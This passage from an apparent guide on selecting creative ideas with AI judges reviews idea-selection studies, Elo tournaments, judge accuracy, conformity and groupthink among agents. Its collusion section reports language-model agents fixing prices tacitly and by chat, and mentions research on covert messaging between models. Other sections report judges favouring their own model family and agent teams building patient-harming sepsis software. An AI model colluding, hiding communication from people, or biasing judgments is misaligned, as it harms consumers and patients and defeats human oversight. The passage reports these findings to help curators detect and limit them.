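
Several follow-up experiments in the thesis tested ways to improve these choices, but the obvious ones failed. In one experiment, thirty students chose ideas from lists that other students had written, and half of them were explicitly told to look for original and feasible ideas. The instructed students' choices were no more original or feasible than those of the rest. In another experiment, some students crossed out their weak ideas while others marked their strong ones. Crossing out left more candidates (10 on average, against 6) but did not lead to a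 better final choice.

A change of one word had a clear effect. Rietzschel gave 85 students the same 50 ideas and asked half of them for the four "best" and the other half for the four "most creative":

| Ideas | Originality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 2.18 | 2.94 |
| Chosen as best | 1.96 | 3.00 |
| Chosen as most creative | 2.78 | 2.79 |

Students who looked for the best ideas chose less original ones than a random draw would have given them. They seem to have recognized the original ideas, because their average ratings of originality and feasibility closely matched those of trained raters, but they preferred other qualities. Those who tried hardest to pick the best ideas also reported trying to pick feasible ones and ones they wanted to see carried out. The ratings were averaged over 85 people, which makes them more reliable than any one person's, so an individual curator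 may judge ideas less accurately.

The effect held when 102 students chose from their own ideas. Students told to be original chose ideas that scored 2.64 for originality, compared with 2.31 for all their ideas, with no reliable loss in feasibility. Students told to draw on their own experience chose ideas that scored 2.12, about the same as their average idea. In both experiments, the students who looked for originality were less satisfied with their choices. A curator shouldn't treat unease about an unusual finalist as evidence against it.

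For the dormitory brief, these results suggest that the curator could first mark the most original ideas in the pool and only then ask which of those a factory could make for under $50. The experiments show how to get more original choices, but not whether those choices would have turned out better, because nobody carried out any of the ideas.

### From forty ideas to a shortlist

The curator can select ideas alone or leave some of the selection to software and model judges. Either way, the first step is to remove duplicates. Two ideas are duplicates if they meet the same need in the same way, even if they are worded differently. High text similarity alone is weak evidence of duplication, as the studies of the "Artificial Hivemind" showed, so it is safer for software to put suspected duplicates side by side than to delete them. The curator can then keep the better-developed version.

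Scoring takes less compute than any other way to rank the remaining ideas. A judge reads and grades one idea at a time, so forty ideas take forty calls. The curator can then add or multiply the grades, and this choice affects how clearly the scores separate the ideas. Suppose the cereal pillow gets 5 for novelty and 1 for usefulness, the charger lamp gets 1 and 5, and the lamp that dims when the roommate falls asleep gets 3 and 4. The sums are 6, 6 and 7, which are close together, while the products are 5, 5 and 12. Multiplying gives a low score to an idea that fails completely on one quality, which fits a definition of creativity that requires both novelty and usefulness.

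Scores often bunch together, and a judge that gives thirty of forty ideas a 4 has not narrowed the pool much. Pairwise comparison avoids this by making the judge choose between two ideas. But forty ideas form 780 pairs, and a model judge should compare each pair in both orders because it may favor whichever idea comes first, which brings the total to 1,560 calls.

A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons. It picks a winner from 32 ideas in 31 matches, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best idea. If the judge picks the better idea 60 percent of the time, the best of the 32 has a 0.6⁵, or 8 percent, chance of winning all five rounds, compared with 3 percent if the judge chose at random. The same idea has a 36 percent chance of surviving the first two rounds, after which eight ideas remain. A curator with a mediocre judge should therefore stop the tournament early and read the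 remaining ideas.

A rating system is more forgiving because a loss only costs an idea some points. The Elo system, which comes from chess, works in three steps:

1. Every idea starts with the same rating, for example 1200.
2. Before a match between ideas A and B, the program calculates A's expected score, E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)). Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76.
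3. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much a single match counts. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

When K is 32 and one new idea beats another, the winner's rating rises from 1200 to 1216 and the loser's falls to 1184. An idea gains more points for beating a much stronger idea than for beating a weak one.

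Google's AI co-scientist, a system of agents that proposes research hypotheses, runs a tournament of this kind. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives it as an example of debate and ranking applied to biomedical hypotheses. As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described it in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), new hypotheses enter with a rating of 1200. A ranking agent decides matches between leading hypotheses by simulating a debate over several turns, and matches between weaker ones by a single comparison, so most of the effort goes where the ranking matters most. Another agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, and the system matches similar ones against each other. Other agents revise the leading hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament.

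The ratings come from the system's own judgments, as Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge. A rating of 1400 means that the system tends to judge an idea better than the others in its pool, which can be true even if every idea in the pool is bad.

None of these rankings protects variety from a judge that overrates lamps. One solution is to sort the ideas into groups, such as sleep, storage and food, and take the best one or two from each. Another is to fill the shortlist one place at a time and subtract a penalty for resembling an idea already on it:

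adjusted score = score − 0.3 × similarity to the closest idea on the shortlist

Suppose the dimming lamp is already on the list. The charger lamp scores 0.75 and has a similarity of 0.8 to it, while the blackout curtain scores 0.65 and has a similarity of 0.2. Subtracting 0.3 times the similarity gives adjusted scores of 0.51 for the charger lamp and 0.59 for the curtain, so the curtain takes second place. The curator can adjust the 0.3 weight, and would raise it for a portfolio of ideas but could leave it low for a single product.

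### How well model judges agree with experts

A tournament depends on its judge's verdicts, and for research proposals these are still poor. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had experienced researchers say which of each pair was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the benchmark kept only the verdicts they were highly confident in. Human experts would agree with these verdicts an estimated 77 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time.

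With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5's result is at the edge of what luck could produce. In the selector-accuracy formula, 60 percent of pairs correct corresponds to an *r* of roughly 0.31, and 77 percent to 0.75. But these values measure agreement with experts, who may themselves be wrong about which proposal would succeed. The test also used pairs that researchers felt sure about, and closer calls would probably be harder for everyone.

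Research proposals may be unusually hard for a model to judge. Judging dormitory products takes less specialized knowledge, and GPT-4o broadly agreed with student readers about the short stories in *LLM Review*. It is safest to test the judge on the actual brief. The curator can rate fifteen or twenty ideas, have the judge rate the same ones, and see how often they agree on which of two ideas is better. The judge should be a different model from the generators, because judges tend to overrate text from their own model family.

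Training can bring a judge closer to a particular standard. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, fine-tuned models on journals' past decisions to judge research pitches. A television company could do something similar with its records of which pitches its showrunners accepted. Such a judge learns what editors or showrunners approve of, including their prejudices, so if they prefer safe ideas, it will rank safe ideas higher.

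### A good proposal and a good result

The curator wants to know how an idea will turn out, and agreement with experts is only a substitute for that. Si, Hashimoto and Yang compared expert ratings of ideas with their outcomes in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier experiment, expert reviewers had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. The new study randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying out the assigned idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

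Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. Reviewers of a finished project can see whether the method worked, while reviewers of a proposal have to guess, and they seem to have overrated the model's ideas. The sample was small and covered one field of computer science, but the result is still a good reason to be suspicious when a model's idea reads well. The same caution may apply to the high purchase-intent ratings of GPT-4's products, since no student had to pay for one.

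Models do much better when they can test their ideas and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine-learning problems. The model under test described an experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the score. The first model then designed the next experiment. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on one chip or after 120 hours had passed, whichever came first. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the human baseline.

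By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline, reaching a comparable score in less than half the computing time. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The study also tested whether models could predict experiment results. The models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same run, and estimated each score. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the error relative to how much scores in that run usually changed from one experiment to the next. Always guessing that the next score will equal the last one gives an error of 0.61, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The models had closed roughly half of the gap between those two figures, and on the current trend they would close 90 percent of it in October 2030.

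Opus 5.5 could thus outperform experts at running a series of experiments even though models were still far from perfect at predicting individual results. Frequent feedback compensates for wrong predictions, because a researcher who gets a score every few hours can quickly drop a bad idea. A manufacturer that picks one product for September gets only one result, months later. TasteVal is therefore better evidence for letting a model plan cheap tests, such as showing sketches of eight products to thirty students, than for letting it pick the winner from forty descriptions.

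Most creative briefs also lack a clear score. On four of the problems, the researchers hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0, and its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had known the scoring method, so the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant.

Two other findings carry over to product ideas:

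- The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A curator who tests products on thirty students should likewise treat two ideas as tied if their ratings differ by less than the ratings would vary from one group of students to another.
- Of 540 final submissions from models, most tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained a newly invented component. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this is not a weakness peculiar to models. It may say more about the problems, which rewarded careful adjustment.

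### What selection costs

Generating ideas has become so easy that choosing and testing them is now more of the work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as running physical experiments.

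Checking AI's output also takes time. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46 percent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking, or at least an hour and three-quarters for someone with average savings. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

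A longer backlog of hypotheses may not be a better one. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If they are right, a backlog can grow without gaining bold ideas.

A curator can read forty ideas of 80 words each, or 3,200 words, in about a quarter of an hour. A thousand ideas of that length come to 80,000 words and take more than five hours to read, before the curator considers which is best. Testing an idea takes far more resources than reading it, so the most promising idea is not always the first one to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* recommends weighing an idea's plausibility, the resources needed to test it and how much the result would reduce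 uncertainty. For example, a short survey on how many students live with someone who keeps different hours would inform decisions about the curtain, the vibrating alarm and the dimming lamp at once.

### How a judge's advice changes the curator's choice

A judge can save the curator time by recommending which ideas to reject, but the recommendation also influences the curator. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), a field experiment with a health innovation competition. Seventy-two experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 entries. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

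Screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. When the AI's recommendation came with an explanation, screeners followed it 12 points more often on subjective criteria, but the explanation made no reliable difference on objective criteria, such as whether an application was complete. Experts were swayed much like other screeners.

This is awkward for a curator because the choice among creative ideas is mostly subjective. A fluent paragraph on why the night-shift curtain has too small a market will probably persuade the curator whether or not it is correct. The extra rejections are also a concern, since unusual ideas tend to have obvious faults that are easy to write about. The curator can reduce the judge's influence by marking favorites before looking at its scores. Ideas on which the two disagree deserve a second look. If there are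 too many ideas for that, the curator can at least read a random sample of the ones the judge rejected.

Advice can also change the ideas once the curator starts to improve the finalists. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people for new uses for car sensors. In the model-led version, a chatbot rewrote each person's idea. In the two human-led versions, the chatbot asked questions or offered tips, and the person rewrote the idea. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and another worked without AI. Car industry experts rated the resulting ideas.

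When the model rewrote the ideas, quality rose substantially, but the ideas became more alike and people felt less ownership of them. The human-led versions also improved quality, without those losses. A second experiment with 640 people and a product-design task supported the findings. Participants refined ideas but did not choose among them, so the experiment provides no evidence about selection. But a curator with five finalists could easily ask one model to polish them all and get back five similar pitches. If the curator instead asks the model for questions about each finalist and answers them personally, the ideas should stay more distinct. It also matters whether the curator still feels responsible for the idea, since someone has to defend it through months of development.

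### When the curator should act

A curator with limited time can spend it on writing the brief, on choosing among groups of ideas, or on approving the last few.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of more than half a million messages to ChatGPT, found that scientists often asked the model what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but usually supplied the idea themselves and had the model refine or evaluate it when they were developing a specific question. The study doesn't show which division of labor leads to better research, but the pattern makes sense, because a person who has chosen a direction knows things about it that the model does not.

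Working on the brief is the most efficient use of time, because a good brief affects every idea in the pool. In one of Rietzschel's experiments, students who worked on the narrower problem of improving lectures had more original ideas than those who worked on improving education in general. However, their final choices were not reliably more original, so the curator still needs to choose carefully even with a better brief.

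Choosing among groups is the best use of the curator's time when the pool is large. Suppose software sorts 1,000 dormitory ideas into thirty kinds. The curator reads three examples of each and picks the five most promising kinds, a judge ranks the ideas within each of those, and the curator reads the top five from each. That comes to 115 ideas and about forty minutes, instead of more than five hours. Because the judge compares only ideas of the same kind, the curator makes the choice between subjects such as sleep and storage, and a judge's bias toward lamps can't eliminate every curtain idea. The curator may still miss an excellent idea in a group that looked dull. With only forty ideas, the curator should avoid that risk by reading them all before any judge ranks them.

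A curator who only approves the last three ideas can do little more than veto them. The better ideas may already be gone, and a preference for feasible ideas will probably determine the choice among the rest. Final approval works well for ruling out ideas based on facts the generators and judges didn't have, such as that the factory can't sew blackout fabric or that the university's fire rules ban anything that hangs over a bunk.

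## Groupthink and collusion: agreement that misleads the curator

Suppose four models rank the finalists for the dormitory brief, and all four put the blackout curtain first. The agreement looks reassuring, but it could have come about in several ways:

| Cause of the agreement | How it might happen here |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Each model has different information, such as a student survey or the factory's costs, and all of it favors the curtain |
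| Shared training | All four learned from much the same web text and have similar taste in products |
| Conformity | One model praised the curtain, and the others read its message before they voted |
| Coordination against the curator's aim | The instructions reward each model for getting its own ideas chosen, so the models trade votes |

Four models' votes are better evidence than one model's only if the votes are at least partly independent. Suppose each model picks the better of two ideas 60 percent of the time, which is how often Claude Fable 5 agreed with experts about research proposals. If all four choose independently and prefer the curtain to the lamp, the chance that the curtain is better is 0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), or 84 percent. If three of them just repeat the first one's choice, the chance is still 60 percent.

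Copying removes most of the benefit even if it happens only some of the time. If the models judge independently in half of all sessions and copy in the other half, a unanimous vote raises the chance only to 63 percent. Most unanimous votes then come from copying, because copying always produces one and independent judges of this quality are unanimous only 16 percent of the time.

### Groupthink

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups can make bad decisions because their members want to agree. He called this groupthink. In his definition, quoted in Value Based Management's *Groupthink*, members' desire for unanimity outweighs their "motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". Montgomery College's *Groupthink* adds that such a group minimizes conflict and reaches a consensus without critical evaluation.

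Janis developed the theory mainly from political failures, such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Case studies of failures can't show how often equally close groups decide well. Experiments have given the theory as a whole only weak support, and they haven't consistently found that close-knit groups make worse decisions. Its claims about leaders have better support. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites laboratory tests in which groups with closed or directive leaders considered fewer alternatives and fewer facts.

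Groups can also overlook facts when no one is trying to preserve harmony. In a hidden-profile experiment, each member gets some shared facts and some private ones, and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones, and were less likely to find the correct answer than groups whose members had all the information. The paper also reports that groups of models reproduce many of these failures. For example, if only one agent's context mentions that students on night shifts sleep at noon, the agents might discuss only desk lamps.

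*GILCID* (2026) looked for groupthink in discussions between agents and found human-like dynamics that shifted their decisions and the positions they expressed. The type of task, the size of the group and authority within it were key factors. Janis attributed groupthink in people to members' attachment to the group, but agents may converge only because they have the same messages in their contexts. A curator can change what each agent reads without knowing which cause applies.

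A leader can also make decisions look more reliable than they are. Bai and colleagues had a simulated hospital department of seven agents discuss 20 published cases of a spinal cord disease. They kept the case reports and risk assessments the same in every run and changed only the personas of the chair, which made the decision, and its deputy. Without a persona, the chair chose to operate immediately in 57 percent of runs. An autocratic chair did so in 93 percent and an avoidant one in 2 percent.

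Both personas made decisions more consistent. All three runs of a case agreed 50 percent of the time without a persona, and 85 to 90 percent of the time with either one. But a fixed habit would produce about as much agreement. A chair that operates immediately 93 percent of the time, whatever the case, will do so three times in a row 80 percent of the time. Similarly, a curator who runs one judge three times and gets the same winner may just be seeing the judge's strong preference for lamps.

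### Conformity to a wrong majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after everyone else in the room had given an obviously wrong answer. His subjects went along with the wrong answer in about 32 percent of trials. When one other person gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5 percent.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models, using nine sets of questions with one correct answer. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often it dropped the answer it had given alone and adopted theirs. In some trials, labels placed the peers in the model's own group or in another one. The groups were arbitrary colors, AI and human participants, or different model families. The table compares the results with a 1990 experiment on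 people:

| Source of the wrong answer | People | Models, answering directly | Models, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group named | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

When the models reasoned before answering, conformity halved and the group labels no longer made a reliable difference on average. One very small model conformed 40.8 percent of the time, which raised the baseline to 13.3 percent. The other eleven averaged about 10.8 percent.

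Models that resisted the other group may not have been thinking more carefully. Conformity dropped the most, to 4.2 percent, with color labels, which are unrelated to who is right. Credentials also affected conformity, which rose to 19.6 percent when the peers were labeled as safety-aligned and fell to 6.2 percent when they were labeled as not safety-aligned.

A correct ally helped the models resist a wrong majority much less than it helps people. When the majority came from the model's own group, an ally from that group left conformity almost unchanged at 16.4 percent, while an ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4 percent. So a single dissenting agent may fail to change the others' answers even when it is right.

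Agents don't need to see a vote to be swayed. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, gave four copies of a model 480 workplace decisions, in which they could approve a case, block it or send it for review. The copies first decided alone. In a second condition, they read vague comments that hinted at support for a wrong option. In a third, they also saw what the other copies had decided alone. The table shows how often they chose correctly:

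| Model | Alone | With vague comments | With comments and private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 56.1% |

Explicit recommendations lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy to 65.5 percent, and the vague comments lowered it slightly further. Neutral comments lowered it only to 75.2 percent. After the vague comments, Gemini was wrong 77 percent of the time when it guessed what most of the others had privately decided.

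Revealing the private decisions restored most of the lost accuracy, except with Llama. This recovery may also reflect conformity, since the majority the agents now saw was usually right. Accuracy only returned to about the level the agents had reached alone, so the exchange was no better than counting their private votes.

The researchers wrote the misleading comments, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents mislead one another on their own. Both studies also used questions with correct answers. Soffer and colleagues cite evidence that conformity rises with difficulty and uncertainty, so choices between product ideas might be more vulnerable to it.

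Some conformity is useful. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) notes that it can spread information through a group as well as suppress good minority views. If one agent points out that fire rules ban curtains over bunks, the others should change their votes. The curator can check that rule, but has nothing to check when an agent changes its vote because "the team seems to like the lamp".

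### When people and agents decide together

A curator may also have human colleagues, and agents can influence what they agree on. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of participants described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds and saw how closely their descriptions matched. The researchers varied the share of participants that were agents and measured how similar the final descriptions were.

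Groups without agents scored 0.695. The score was 8 percent higher when agents made up 12.5 percent of the group, because the agents adapted to the people and helped them converge. It was 23 percent lower with one-third agents and 15 percent lower with half. With 75 percent agents it recovered to 0.725, but the people were now adapting to the agents.

A curator therefore can't tell from the strength of the agreement who led it. The groups with 12.5 and 75 percent agents agreed about equally strongly, but comparisons with real objects or animals, such as a rabbit, made up 80 percent of descriptions with fewer agents and 5 percent with more. The agents' descriptions had been more alike than the people's from the start, which Chen and colleagues attribute to shared training. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, then gradually adopted it. A curator with human colleagues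 should collect the colleagues' ratings before they see what the models chose.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Agents in a team can also accept a flawed result because none of them checks the whole thing. *Aligning AI Teams* tested this with a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. They built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the data used, so the agents had to decide how to balance safety and cost.

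With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than software written by a single agent did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone or in one team is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another team.

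The sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did. The table shows how much each setup improved on the plain team, averaged over the five models, and how much of the improvement these three behaviors could account for statistically:

| Setup | Additional sepsis cases caught | Share accounted for |
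|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The group chat's improvement was not statistically reliable.

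In a third task, which was closer to brainstorming, teams of eleven or twelve agents exchanged ideas for consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, and adding an independent ethics lead raised the score above the single agent's. The gaps were smaller with most newer models. Another Claude model did the scoring, but any general preference for Claude's writing should have affected teams and single agents alike.

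For the dormitory brief, this suggests putting one agent in charge of checking every finalist against the whole brief, including the price limit and the fire rules. That agent should be able to send an idea back with a reason, and the curator should see both the idea and the reason. The experiments measured safety and ethics, so they don't show that a lead would improve the ideas.

### Private answers, hidden identities and dissent

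Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's judgment before it sees the others'. *Phantom Consensus* goes further and suggests keeping those private votes as the official result. If the agents then discuss the finalists, the curator can require any agent that changes its vote to name the new fact behind the change. A changed vote is a reason to reconsider an idea only if a new fact prompted it.

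It also makes sense to remove names, job titles, credentials and model families from the messages agents read, because the results with color labels and credentials show that such details can affect answers. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that a deciding agent was also swayed by the number of opponents, the length of their arguments and their rhetorical style, and hiding identities leaves these influences in place. The curator could limit each agent to one argument of 50 words per idea, and have a program merge repeated arguments so that repetition adds no weight.

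The traditional remedy for groupthink is a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the favored option. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, review its weaknesses. The advocate often doesn't hold the opposing view, may face social consequences for challenging powerful members, and can't accurately represent objections others have kept to themselves.

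Lee and colleagues tested two alternatives with 96 people, in groups of three senior members and one junior member. When a model regularly posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. When it also passed on the junior member's private objections as if they were its own, junior members took part more but felt less psychologically safe and less satisfied. The study focused on how people experienced the discussion, so it doesn't show that either method led to better decisions.

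An agent probably faces no social penalty for dissenting, but it still matters whether its dissent is assigned or genuine. An agent instructed to criticize the blackout curtain will find faults in it however good it is. Its list of faults may be useful, but its objection is not evidence against the curtain. If an agent without that instruction ranked the curtain last in a private vote, that is some evidence against it. The curator can find that agent in the saved votes and ask for its reasons.

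Assigned dissent can still slow a discussion that is converging too fast. Bai and colleagues cite research on medical teams of agents that agreed too early unless they included an agent assigned to dissent. But a correct ally did little to help the models that Soffer and colleagues tested, so the dissenter should report directly to the curator without having to persuade the other agents first.

### Tacit and explicit collusion

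*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as AI agents cooperating in undesired ways. In explicit collusion, agents agree through messages, for example by promising to rank each other's ideas first. In tacit collusion, they reach a similar result by reacting to one another's visible actions. For example, agents that see the votes after every round might start to favor whoever voted for them.

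Most of the evidence on collusion comes from pricing. Competing sellers have a reason to undercut one another, but they all earn more if prices stay high. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, published in 2020, studied pricing algorithms that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error from past rewards. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They kept prices high by punishing a rival's price cut with temporary cuts of their own, then gradually returning to higher prices.

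Language models can do this without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices over many rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to seek the highest long-term profit, with no mention of cooperation, price wars or the fact that the rival was a computer. The agents could not exchange messages, yet prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The result held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

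Small changes in the instructions affected prices, which were higher when the text repeated that long-term profit was the goal than when it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Fish and colleagues also replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars, and the agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows that concern about price wars was a cause of the high prices.

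The effect depends on who is competing. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 that also could not communicate:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents aiming for long-term profit | 22% |
| One aiming for long-term and one for immediate profit | 10% |
| Two, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
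| Two, one with a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three agents aiming for long-term profit | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Using models of different sizes did little to prevent coordination, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Giving the models different goals or information weakened coordination more. The task's format also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices could stay high when agents saw the full price history and set one price each round. When agents worked from summaries of their own profits and set a range of possible prices, prices moved toward competitive levels. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

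Other agents have colluded explicitly. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, agents told only to maximize profit could use an optional chat channel, and models from every major developer used it to fix prices. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

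Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns pricing software in general. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), profit margins at German gas stations rose when both stations in a local pair used such software, but not when only one did.

None of these studies observed collusion in idea generation. They show that agents can coordinate without being told to collude, but those agents earned more by coordinating, could see their rivals' actions and met the same rivals repeatedly. A tournament creates all three conditions if agents try to maximize their own ideas' ratings, vote on one another's ideas and see the results of each round. The conditions are absent when four models each submit ten ideas and never see a score. The curator can avoid the tournament design by using separate judges in fresh sessions and hiding the scores from the generators. Researchers are also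 studying whether models could communicate in ways that people reading their messages would not notice, so a harmless-looking transcript does not rule out coordination.

### Judges that favor related models

A judge may keep promoting ideas from its own model family because of a bias that can look like collusion with the generator. Researchers have measured this bias in judges that had no contact with the generators.

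Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared four families of open-weight models in 9,312 judgments. Each judge chose between answers from two families, and no judge saw its own answers. The table shows the average share of a comparison that each family's answers won, with half a point each when a judge's verdict depended on the order of the answers:

| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Judges from the other families |
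|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

A fair test of whether a judge favors its own model family compares it with other judges on the same answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about half the wins, which looks unbiased on its own, but the other judges gave those answers only 42.1 percent. The Qwen judge seemed to be the most biased, but the other judges also often chose Qwen's answers, so part of its preference reflected the quality of the answers.

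Familiarity may explain much of the bias. On average, each token of a related model's answer was about twice as predictable to a judge as a token from another family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the statistical effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61 percent. A judge could favor a related generator just because its wording resembles what the judge would have written. The analysis doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favored their own programming answers over equally predictable ones, though hardly any preference remained on health questions.

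The bias may be smaller or less consistent in creative work. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had models judge other models' feedback on stories. Compared with the other judges, a Gemma judge favored its own family by 3.8 percentage points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own.

A judge's small preference for answers from its own model family can add up over a knockout tournament. In *Who Judges Matters*, answers from the judge's family won 55.1 percent of the time on average, and other answers 48.3 percent. If those chances applied to every match, an idea from the judge's family would win a five-round tournament 5.1 percent of the time, and another idea 2.6 percent. The bias would nearly double an idea's chance of winning, without any agreement between the models.

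### Checks for the curator

Hiding the sources is the easiest check, and it keeps a famous name from swaying either the curator or the models. It does little against self-preference, though, because a judge can respond to familiar wording without knowing where it came from. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8 percent.

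The curator should therefore also swap judges while keeping the ideas the same. Suppose models A and B each supply ten ideas, and both models score all twenty:

| Average score | Ideas from A | Ideas from B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Judge B | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Judge A scores its own model's ideas 0.6 points higher than the other model's, and judge B scores its own 0.2 points higher. Unbiased judges would put the same model ahead by the same amount, so the two judges' biases add up to 0.8 points, an average of 0.4 each. A judge that gives every idea an extra point doesn't change this result, because both of its averages rise equally. With only ten ideas per model, a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

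The curator can't tell from the scores which judge is biased, so they need blind human ratings of the same ideas. If people rate A's ideas 0.2 points higher than B's, the two judges are equally biased. If they rate them 0.6 points higher, all of the bias comes from judge B. A second human rater would help, because people disagree too. The two annotators whose ratings Awuni and colleagues used agreed on only 66.5 percent of pairs. Human ratings can also reveal mistakes that all the models share, which swapping models might never reveal.

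The curator should check separately whether the order of the ideas affects the verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, 55 percent of verdicts changed when the two answers switched places. If a judge names a different winner after the switch, the curator should record a tie.

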